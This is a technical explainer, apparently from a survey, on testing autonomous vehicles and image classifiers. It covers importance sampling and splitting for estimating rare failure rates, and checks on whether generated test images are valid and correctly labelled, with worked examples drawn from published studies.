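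The result depends on the reference driver. One that takes three quarters of a second to react needs about 22 metres to stop from 50 km/h, while one that takes a tenth of a second needs about 13. If the child appears 18 metres ahead, the crash counts as unavoidable with the first driver as the reference and as a failure with the second. A human delay may be fair for comparing a car with people, but it would class some crashes as unavoidable even though the machine could have reacted fast enough to prevent them.

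Searches can also produce roads with bends tighter than design guidelines allow. Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus to find roads on which a lane-keeping car left its lane, then compared them with American guidelines, which set a minimum bend radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which a well-trained network failed met the guideline, by about four inches, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained network. They took this as evidence that the better network fails only in extreme cases.

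A road that breaks the guideline may still be drivable, though. The tightest bends on the better network's non-compliant roads had an average radius of 37 feet, or 11.4 metres. Taking such a bend at 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) requires a sideways acceleration of 6.7² / 11.4, or about 3.9 metres per second squared, roughly half of what the tyres in the braking example can provide. A careful driver could probably manage it, so these failures are avoidable, though they may be irrelevant because such bends are rare.

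When the test begins also matters. If the scene starts when the child appears 12 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the human-like reference driver can't stop in time. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 km/h beside a row of parked vans, and from that speed the reference driver needs about 11 metres to stop. To catch a system that drives too fast past the vans, a tester has to start the scene earlier and let both the system and the reference driver choose their own speeds.

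## Estimating failure rates from deliberately biased samples

A tester who uses a search to collect 500 crashes still doesn't know how often the car will crash, because the search was biased towards crashes. All 500 might happen only with a combination of speed, distance and coat colour that occurs once in a million trips. Stanford's page on black-box safety validation separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how likely failure is. For the third, the tester has to know how often each situation occurs in use.

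Plain random sampling measures the rate directly, but slowly. If a system fails on a share f of its inputs and the tester runs n tests, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of f, is

relative error = √((1 − f) / (n f))

Estimating a failure rate f with a relative error of 10% takes 100(1 − f)/f tests. When f is 1 in 10,000, that is 999,900 tests, far more than the 30,000 failure-free tests that the rule of three requires to set that rate as an upper limit.

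### Weighting each failure

*Importance sampling* lets the tester run dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use, q(x) the probability with which the tester chooses it, and fail(x) 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

failure rate = Σ p(x) fail(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

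The last sum is an average over tests drawn from q, in which a pass counts as zero and a failure counts as its *weight*, p(x)/q(x).

For example, heavy rain might make up 1% of driving but half of a tester's 1,000 simulated drives. A failure in heavy rain then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car fails ten times in heavy rain and never in other conditions, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. Without the weights, it would be 1 in 100.

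A good q greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and q makes failures occur in 10% of tests while keeping their relative frequencies. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and setting f to 0.1 in the formula for the relative error gives 900 tests instead of a million. The perfect q would produce only failures, so one test would be enough, but constructing it requires dividing p by the failure rate, which is the number the tester is trying to estimate.

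### A kind of failure that the tests never reach

In the rain example, one failure in dry weather would have added 1.98/1,000 to the estimate, which is ten times the estimate itself. The estimate is right on average only if q gives every situation in which the system can fail some chance of being sampled, and it is reliable only if that chance is not tiny.

Suppose a detector fails on 10 in 100,000 inputs, 6 with people in dark coats and 4 with wheelchair users. The tester knows about the coats and chooses a q that produces those failures in 10% of tests, but wheelchair failures in only one in a million. A run of 900 tests will almost certainly contain about 90 dark-coat failures and no wheelchair failures. The estimate will be about 6 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.8 to 7.2. The true rate of 10 is far outside that interval, but the tester can't tell this from the results. In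 about one in 1,100 such runs, a wheelchair failure appears. Its weight is 40, so the estimate jumps to more than 4%.

Drawing a tenth of the tests from p is a common safeguard. It caps every weight at ten, so an unexpected failure can't distort the estimate as badly, but 900 tests would still miss the wheelchair users more than 99% of the time.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) reports an extreme case from a simulator. A car follows another at 70 km/h, the front car brakes, and the car behind crashes if its detector misses the obstacle for long enough. The naive q made the detector miss the obstacle in half of all frames, at random. It caused crashes in 77 of 100 runs and gave a crash probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, with a standard error of only 18%. A q fitted to the problem gave 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. The naive runs included many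 misses at distances where a miss is harmless, which made each run extremely improbable, and they almost never included the more likely kind of crash, in which the detector misses the obstacle only at the end. Running 1,000 naive tests instead of 100 raised the estimate by four orders of magnitude, but it was still about 29 orders of magnitude below the estimate from the fitted q.

### Splitting a rare failure into commoner steps

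*Multilevel splitting* avoids choosing a q. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) attributes it to Kahn and Harris in 1951. For the child who steps out from behind a van, it could work like this:

1. Run 1,000 simulations with the frequencies of real traffic, and record the smallest gap between car and child in each.
2. Find the gap that only the 100 most dangerous runs went below, say 4 metres. The chance of going below 4 metres is then about 0.1.
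3. Discard the other 900 runs and replace them with copies of the 100. Restart each copy from the moment its gap first fell below 4 metres, with new random numbers, so that it ends differently.
4. Find the gap that the worst 100 of these 1,000 runs went below, and repeat until the threshold is contact.
5. Multiply the shares.

If contact is the fourth threshold and every share is 0.1, the crash probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Estimating it takes 3,700 runs, of which 2,700 are partial. If the copies were independent, the relative error would be √(4 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or 19%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 13,300 runs. The true error is larger because copies of the same run resemble each other. Plain sampling would need about a million runs to reach 10%.

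The method needs a graded score, such as the gap. It can miss a kind of crash that begins with a wide gap, because step 3 discards the runs that looked safe. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) acknowledge in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the number of samples limits how many kinds of failure the method finds. They used it on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles with about a hundredth of the simulations standard methods need.

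The restarts in step 3 come from *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024). In the paper's simulated lane changes, splitting gave better estimates than both plain sampling and importance sampling, with fewer runs.

### Learning where to sample

When failures depend on long sequences of events, a good q is hard to choose by hand. The *cross-entropy method* fits q in rounds. In each round, a program runs a batch of tests drawn from q, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, and adjusts q to make similar tests more likely. Each kept test counts in proportion to its weight, which shifts q towards failures that are likely in reality.

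Innes and Ramamoorthy built their successful sampling distribution, q, over ten rounds of 100 runs. Under q, the detector's accuracy was almost unchanged at safe distances but fell as the cars came close, and 52 of the final 100 runs ended in a crash. The standard error was still 76% of the estimated failure rate, and they could not check the estimate against plain sampling, which produced no crashes in 10,000 runs.

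A program that learns from the failures it has found can miss others. In a test problem with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows an existing method missing the third and giving a biased probability. The paper proposes a q with heavier tails, which samples distant situations more often. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) replaces the fitted formula with a diffusion model that generates sensor errors. In one scenario, the diffusion model scored 0.43 for coverage of the true failures, compared with 0.24 for cross-entropy, so it still missed many.

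### Training the surrounding traffic

The best-known learned q determines how simulated drivers behave. Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023) built a model of ordinary traffic from recordings made in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each surrounding car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: changing lane to either side, or one of 31 accelerations. These probabilities are p. A neural network then learns when the most threatening car should do something dangerous, and with what probability.

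The weight of a whole drive is the product of p/q over all its moments, and a product of thousands of factors can become very large or close to zero. Feng and colleagues limit this by changing one car's behaviour at only a few critical moments, so q equals p and the factor is 1 at all the others.

They trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. Crashes are so rare that the network would learn nothing from almost all the training data. The *dense* version deletes the moments when no manoeuvre could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins up the rest. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

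The reward penalises each crash according to its weight, because heavily weighted crashes make the estimate erratic. But a network can also avoid the penalty by never causing such crashes, and when the network gathered its own training data, the resulting q did underestimate the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore gathered the data with a fixed rule that, at critical moments, tries a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

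The table compares the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
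| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The evidence for the first row is strong. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and found a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test. In the trained traffic, the raw rate was 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times as high, and applying the weights brought it back into agreement with the ordinary-traffic rate. About 9,300 tests would have been enough if all the crashes had carried the same weight, but the uneven weights meant that roughly ten times as many were needed.

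The track figures are weaker. The full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, so the team used simpler driver models, and the resulting rates apply to that simpler traffic. The 156 tests could also easily have missed a kind of crash that the trained traffic produces in 1 test in 100. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the experiment didn't test whether its cameras and lidar could detect them.

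### Successors in 2026

The same research group has since turned the method into a proposed safety test for outside assessors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds human error to the traffic model. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and a program adjusts those chances until the mix of crashes matches police statistics. The program calculates each adjustment as if doubling the chance of an error doubled the crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so the program repeats the adjustment in steps.

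*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that its simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the model was tuned to such records, the match is little evidence of how well it would predict crashes with a self-driving car, whose weaknesses differ from a person's.

Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, around 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation would estimate a crash rate that high to 30% precision in about 10,000 miles, so there was little need for a faster method. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles. The laps also revealed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers fixed it. But the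 team again bypassed perception by giving the car the true positions of everything around it.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck system by adding noise to the perceived position of a car cutting in ahead. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. A reinforcement-learning method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but they all followed much the same pattern and were extremely improbable under the noise model. A diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and far more likely. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues used the methods to find and classify failures, so the 94.6% is not an estimate of the truck's crash rate.

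### No probability for a photograph

All these weights require p(x), which testers can estimate when x is a few numbers. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 recorded examples of cars cutting in to find how often each combination of gap and relative speed occurs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) estimates p for inputs with two coordinates by dividing a square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The same grid for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, would have 250^784, or about 10^1880, cells, almost all of them empty however many digits the tester collected. No two recorded camera frames are identical, so counting can't show how much likelier one frame is than another.

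One way round this is to weight the scene instead of the picture. Let θ be the settings of a simulator, such as rain, light and traffic, and let r(x | θ) be the probability that it draws image x from them. If the simulator draws in the same way whichever settings the tester favours, that part cancels:

p(θ) r(x | θ) / [q(θ) r(x | θ)] = p(θ) / q(θ)

The tester then needs frequencies only for the settings. Norden and colleagues could test OpenPilot with its camera network included because the weights depended on the simulated scene and traffic. The method assumes that the settings' frequencies are right, that features without a setting are already as common as in reality, and that the network reacts to simulated images as it would to real ones. The last assumption may be false here because of the reality gap. Drivers had covered more than 10 million miles with OpenPilot. At one failure per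 1,250 miles, that would mean about 8,000 failures, yet Norden and colleagues noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Attentive drivers may have prevented incidents, or the simulated images may have confused the network.

A generative model provides another substitute. It draws its latent numbers from a known bell-shaped distribution, so a tester can favour some of them and calculate the weights exactly. But p is then the generator's distribution, and the estimate is right only if the generator produces each kind of image as often as the camera would. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) reports that classifiers failed on 16% of real test photographs of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. They failed less often on generated images, perhaps because the generator favours typical examples, so a failure rate calculated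 from those images would be too low.

Having many latent numbers also limits how far q can differ from p. If a tester shifts the mean of each of 512 latent numbers by a fifth of a standard deviation, the average weight is 1 but the average squared weight is e^(512 × 0.04), or about 800 million. A handful of tests would then determine almost the entire estimate.

### Modelling the mistakes instead of the images

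A *perception error model* takes a short description of the scene instead of an image and gives the probability that the detector will make a mistake. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained theirs in 2022 on a real detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in the KITTI photographs, using 14 numbers to describe the type of vehicle, its position, its angle and how much of it was hidden. The simulator then draws detections and misses at random with those probabilities, and p is the product of the probabilities of the outcomes drawn.

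The model had no information about weather or time of day and could not produce false detections, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. Given one obstacle that the detector had found and one that it had missed, the model rated the found one as easier about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Misses therefore depend heavily on factors that the 14 numbers do not include.

This matters because their model treats successive frames as independent once it has those numbers. In their own illustration, a detector that misses 1% of frames causes a crash only if it misses 20 in a row, and the probability of that is 0.01^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But another detector with the same accuracy could miss every frame of one vehicle in a hundred, perhaps those of an unusual colour, and it would crash in 1% of its encounters with vehicles. The estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the braking scenario depends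 on the same assumption of independence. Their 2024 model can make errors similar in similar scenes, which is more believable.

Measuring the truck's real sensor noise is expensive, so Warner and colleagues took p from a specification that allows a typical error of 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation. That holds for the size of the errors but not their persistence. Independent noise places the other car too far ahead in 20 consecutive readings about once in a million tries, whereas a misaligned sensor with smaller errors could do so every time.

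For a single network, a simpler solution is to sample from recorded images. Each frame in a store of a million has a probability of one in a million, so the tester can choose any q and calculate the weights without modelling the images. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) and *DeepSample* (2024) both describe methods of this kind, which favour images that the network probably gets wrong. Suppose the network misses 100 pedestrians in the million frames, and 90 of those misses are among the 10,000 frames on which it is least certain. Labelling 5,000 of those 10,000 frames would reveal about 45 misses, while labelling 5,000 drawn at random from the full million would probably reveal one or none. The tester still has to sample the frames on which the network is confident to find the other ten misses, and the result covers only what the cameras recorded.

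### Heavy rain at a fifth of its true frequency

An error in p causes an error in the estimated failure rate. In the desert-city example, the system fails on 1 in 1,000 images with rain and 1 in 100,000 without. Suppose that only heavy rain causes the higher rate, and that heavy rain makes up 5% of driving but the tester estimates 1% from weather records.

true rate = 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000595, or 1 in 16,800

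estimated rate = 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.0000199, or 1 in 50,300

The estimate is three times too low, and it would be five times too low if every failure occurred in heavy rain. More tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives guarantees for a limited number of samples, but guarantees of this kind account for random sampling error and assume that p is correct.

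When a crash requires a sequence of perception mistakes, errors in their estimated probabilities multiply. If a perception error model estimates a 1% chance of a miss and the true chance is 2%, the estimated probability of 20 misses in a row is too low by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes ignoring how likely each scenario is and measuring the share of all possible scenarios that a car handles safely. In its analysis, this share ranks very safe cars in roughly the same order as crash probability does. But the share doesn't give a crash rate, because it counts common and very rare scenarios equally. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) keeps the probabilities and examines which cautious claims a tester can still justify when driving records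 are coarse.

In the rain example, a tester could report the two failure rates separately, since neither depends on how often it rains, and give the overall rate as a range. If heavy rain makes up between 1% and 5% of driving, the detector fails on between 1 in 50,300 and 1 in 16,800 images. Better weather records would narrow that range more than another million tests would.

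## Checking that generated inputs are valid and correctly labelled

Better weather records don't help if some of the failures a tester counts aren't failures at all. Suppose a team generates 100,000 images to test a classifier that gets 0.5% of valid images wrong. If 1% of the generated images are invalid or carry the wrong label, and the test program counts each of these as a failure, the totals are:

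false failures = 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

real failures = 0.005 × 99,000 = 495

About two thirds of the 1,495 reported failures are false, although 99% of the images are good. If b is the share of bad images and f is the failure rate on good ones, then

share of reported failures that are false = b / [b + (1 − b)f]

This share grows as the system improves. If engineers reduce f to 0.05%, about 95% of the reported failures will be false.

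A mislabelled image can also hide a failure. If a generator turns a 5 into a 6 and the classifier still outputs 5, the test program records a pass even though the classifier is wrong. Reviewers who check only the reported failures will miss this mistake.

Looking at the reported failures is still worthwhile and can be quick. People needed about two seconds per picture in the experiment by Byun's team, so one person could look through 1,495 simple images in 50 minutes. Street scenes take longer, and manual checking is too slow for a search program that needs a verdict on each image before it generates the next. Researchers have therefore written *validators*, programs that classify generated inputs as valid or invalid.

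### Rebuilding an image to see whether it is familiar

The two best-known validators both rebuild each image with a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the system under test. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits will usually rebuild a digit well and a shoe badly. The *reconstruction error* is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, such as the average squared difference between their pixels. Both validators reject an image if this error is above a threshold.

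SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues developed in 2020 for driving systems, sets its threshold using only normal images. It measures the reconstruction error of each training image and fits a Gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right-hand tail, to these errors. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of normal images the validator may wrongly reject. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the error value with 1% of the area under the curve to its right.

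DAIV, short for Distribution-Aware Input Validation, also needs a set of anomalies. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced the method. Its decoder gives each pixel x a predicted brightness μ and a spread σ, which is small where the prediction is confident. Leaving out a constant, the image's score is

score = −Σ [(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ]

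and a low score means a poor match. For handwritten digits, the anomalies were pictures of clothing. DAIV tries many thresholds on a mixture of digits and clothing, and keeps the one with the highest *F-measure*:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of rejected images that are clothing, and R is the share of clothing images that the validator rejects. With the chosen threshold, DAIV wrongly rejected 0.3% of ordinary digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing. For photographs of house numbers, with CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles as anomalies, it wrongly rejected 2.4% of the house numbers and accepted 6.2% of the anomalies.

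These error rates are low partly because the task is easy. When a digit generator fails, it produces a smudge or something halfway between a 4 and a 9, which is much harder to tell from a valid digit than a shirt is.

### 42% invalid, according to a program

Dola and colleagues were the first to show how many invalid inputs test generators might produce. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four networks that read handwritten digits and four that read house numbers. DAIV rejected 42% of the generated images on average, and every image from DeepConcolic.

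Including rejected images could also make a test set seem more thorough. On one digit-recognition network, DeepXplore's accepted images activated 69% of the neurons. Adding the rejected images raised that share to 81%, so a tester relying on neuron coverage would have had a reason to keep them.

With 200 seeds per network, adding DAIV's score to the objective of DeepXplore's search raised the number of accepted failures from 36 to 191 for the digit networks and from 85 to 141 for the house-number networks. But DAIV also determined which failures were accepted, and a search that raises a validator's score will find invalid images that the validator wrongly accepts as well as valid ones.

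For one digit-recognition network, the validator DAIV rejected fewer than 1% of the images DLFuzz generated, while another validator, based on PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, rejected all of them. The study didn't have people check the images, so it couldn't show which validator was more accurate.

### 220 people and five generators

Riccio and Tonella asked people whether an image was valid and whether it still had its original label. They compared five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which changes numbers inside a generative model.

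For both digit tasks, each tool started from a 5 and produced 100 images per task. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every tool except DeepJanus started from a pizza and produced 20 images. DeepJanus was left out because nobody had a suitable model of a pizza. All the images produced changed the classifier's answer. The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site and showed each image to two of them, who could choose a class or say that the image didn't belong to the task. They discarded an image if the two people disagreed about whether it was valid.

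The last column of the table is the share of images that were valid multiplied by the share of valid images that kept their label. It estimates what share of the tool's reported failures were real.

| Images and tool | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People found valid | Valid images that kept their label | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
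| Handwritten digits, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| Handwritten digits, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| Handwritten digits, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| House numbers, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| House numbers, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| House numbers, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
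| House numbers, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet pizzas, DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet pizzas, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet pizzas, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet pizzas, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the two validators accepted 84% of the images and people accepted 88%. Wrong labels were a bigger problem than invalid images. Only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label on average.

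For SINVAD's house numbers, 0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08, so if a team collected 100 failures with it, about eight would be real. In most of the others, the search had turned the 5 into a different, clearly readable digit. In one case the 5 had become a 1, and the classifier was marked wrong for not answering 5. Neither validator could have caught this, because their scores measure whether an image resembles the training images as a whole, whatever its label, and a clear 1 does.

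### Accepting nonsense and rejecting legible numbers

The validators made opposite mistakes on two sets of images. They accepted all of SINVAD's pizza images, although people found only 60% of them valid. They rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house-number images, although people found 61% of those valid. People rejected the only house-number image that SelfOracle accepted.

ImageNet's photographs contain so many edges, colours and textures that an autoencoder trained on them can rebuild almost anything. Some of SINVAD's images were patchworks of these details with no recognisable object, and the autoencoder still rebuilt them well. DAIV's anomalies were photographs of celebrities' faces, which the autoencoder could also rebuild, so no threshold separated them well from ordinary ImageNet pictures.

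The house-number photographs are in colour and show real walls and door plates. DeepJanus redrew the digits as black-and-white shapes, a kind of image the autoencoder had not been trained to reconstruct. Many of the digits were still readable, because people recognise digits more by shape than by colour.

Faint noise causes the same kind of mistake. The background of an MNIST digit is black, so DAIV's decoder can predict it with a very small spread. Suppose this spread, σ, is 0.05 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If noise raises a pixel to 0.1, a dark grey, the score falls by 0.1² / (2 × 0.05²) = 2. The same noise across 500 background pixels lowers the score by 1,000, though a person would barely notice it. This helps explain why DAIV rejected 63% of DLFuzz's digits when people accepted all of them. It also means that the 42% Dola and colleagues measured is better interpreted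 as the share of images unlike the training data than as the share nobody could read.

An image can also have a low reconstruction error simply because it is plain. Dola and colleagues warn that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can score images of house numbers higher than CIFAR-10's own images, so they avoided using CIFAR-10 as a training set.

### 78% agreement is less than it seems

The validators' results matched people's judgements 78% of the time on average. Riccio and Tonella report 75% for DAIV and 82% for SelfOracle, and call this a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a program that accepted every image would have matched people 88% of the time.

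The counts behind these averages show that the validators helped little. The two people agreed on 914 images, calling 819 valid and 95 invalid.

| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid images rejected, out of 95 | 40 | 29 |
| Valid images rejected, out of 819 | 216 | 107 |
| Valid share of the accepted images | 92% | 92% |

Before any filtering, 90% of the images were valid. Filtering with DAIV would have raised that to 92% but removed a quarter of the valid images. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house-number images generated by DeepJanus, and it rejected almost every image in that group. People judged 19 of the handwritten digits invalid, but both validators accepted all 19.

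*Cohen's kappa* is a fairer measure than plain agreement because it allows for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Calculated from the same counts, kappa is 0.09 for DAIV and 0.15 for SelfOracle.

SelfOracle may have done poorly partly because Riccio and Tonella set its false-alarm rate to 0.01%, at which it should reject only about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images. A higher rate would make SelfOracle catch more invalid images, but also reject more of the noisy digits that people can read.

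### How far the study reaches

Each data set had only one starting class, so the results might differ for other classes, such as a cat or the digit 1, which has fewer strokes to alter. The ImageNet samples were also very small. People disagreed about half of SINVAD's 20 pizza images, which left 10. The 60% is therefore 6 images out of 10, which is compatible with a true share from 26% to 88%.

Discarding images that two people disagree about makes the generators look better, because a person can hardly label such images with confidence. If every such image counted as invalid, the share of valid house-number images would fall from 81% to 59%. Maryam and colleagues kept disputed images in the total when they calculated their percentages, which is one reason their generators appear to do worse. They also used 364 people instead of automated validators, because the validators ignore labels.

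The comparison suggests that limiting a generator's internal values can reduce the number of invalid images. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations used the same ready-made GAN for the pizzas, but only Feature Perturbations kept the GAN's internal values within the range observed during training. People judged all of its pizzas valid. Maryam and colleagues put a similar limit on latent numbers and report that early trials showed it was essential. With that limit, they found no clear sign that larger changes to these numbers made the images less valid.

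### Which images people should check

Checking a random sample of all generated images can be misleading when real failures are rare. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that edits photographs with a text-guided diffusion model. People looked at 300 edited images and gave 99.7% of them the right label, a far better result than any of the latent searches achieved on house numbers. But the 300 images were drawn from everything the tool had generated, including images that the classifier got right. If 0.3% of all images are bad and the classifier fails on 0.5% of the good ones, then by the formula at the start, 38% of the failures are false.

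Sampling from the reported failures avoids this problem. Suppose a team has 600 reported failures, checks 100 of them at random, and finds that 38 are real. The estimated share of real failures is 38%, give or take about 9.5 percentage points, or roughly 170 to 285 of the 600. That is precise enough to compare two generators, but somebody still has to check the other 500 to find out which of them are real.

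### Asking people only about the doubtful images

A validator can check the easy images and leave the rest to people. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, tried this with SmartInside AI, whose networks detect faults in power-line equipment. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how a network would perform in Canadian weather. It used an image-editing diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow, each at three strengths, to 847 photographs.

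Only 54% of the edited images that the labellers agreed on were valid. In some of the invalid ones, the snow hid everything, and in others, the snowflakes made no sense. If a photograph shows a cracked insulator, the snowy version must also show the same crack, because an edit that smooths it away makes a faulty part look sound. The two hired labellers could reject distorted pictures but couldn't judge the cracks, so specialists from the company checked every image that the labellers had passed.

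The researchers' tool, HiL-TV, compares each edited image with its original:

1. People label part of the set, for example 10% of it.
2. The tool calculates 13 measures of how alike the two images in each pair are. They range from plain pixel differences to differences in a neural network's internal response.
3. It trains a small classifier to predict from these 13 numbers whether the edited image is valid.
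4. It accepts each prediction whose confidence is above a chosen level, such as 95%.
5. People label a small batch of the remaining images, and the tool retrains the classifier. It repeats the last two steps until no images remain.

A procedure like this, in which a program requests labels as it learns, is called *active learning*. HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy, at least 12.9 percentage points higher than validators that used a single measure and the same amount of human labelling.

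How much work it saved depended on the images. The public set in the table consists of CIFAR-10 photographs with changes such as frost and altered contrast. The accuracy figures include the images that people labelled, which are correct by definition, so the last column gives the error rate for only the images that the program decided alone.

| Images | Labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Errors among the program's own decisions |
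|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power lines | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

For the power lines, a fifth of the labelling was enough for 96% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, 99% accuracy required people to label more than four fifths of the images, which saves very little work. The experiment also used stored labels in place of human answers, so it did not account for fatigue or mistakes.

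Ghobari and colleagues also measured how well each of the 13 numbers predicted validity. Reconstruction error was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.02 on the power lines and −0.09 on CIFAR-10. They suspect that their autoencoder's design didn't suit the power-line images. If so, that is a drawback in itself, because few teams have the expertise to tune an autoencoder. The best of the 13 for the power lines had a correlation of 0.78 there but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10. A team would therefore have to label some images and retrain the classifier for each new kind of image.

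The method needs an original image for comparison, so it works for a photograph with added snow but not for a street scene that a diffusion model generated from noise.

### Vision-language models as judges

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a text question, and answers in text. Unlike an autoencoder, it can check the label as well as the image. A tester can ask which digit a picture shows, or whether a pedestrian is still there after an edit. Researchers have also begun to design validators to match human judgement directly, as in *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026).

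The clearest evidence about errors comes from synthetic images made for training. *VisionFoundry* (2026) uses a vision-language model to discard generated images that don't match their intended answer. In an audit of 140 images, 31 were wrong, and the model had accepted only one of these. It had also rejected 10 of the 109 correct images. Filtering reduced the share of wrong images from 22% to 1%, and agreement between the model and the audit, measured by kappa, was 0.79.

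If the model did equally well on the 1,495 reported failures from the start of this section, it would leave 32 false failures and 449 real ones, so 7% of the remaining failures would be false. But one miss in 31 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17%, which would raise that share to about 27%. Failures may also be harder to judge than ordinary generated images, since a search tends to produce borderline cases.

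When a model checks generated images, its agreement with people can depend heavily on how the tester asks the question. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, had 41 people answer 365 questions about generated images, and its automatic evaluation agreed with them on 95.3%. On 117 questions that depended on finding evidence in the picture, the model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% when it had to ground its answer in that evidence first.

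Some models also agree with experts more than others do. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four models' labels with experts' labels on 2,400 generated images. Kappa ranged from 0.47 for the weakest model to 0.81 for the strongest, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. A judge that worked in one study may not work on a team's own images, but the team can check by repeating this comparison on a few hundred of them.

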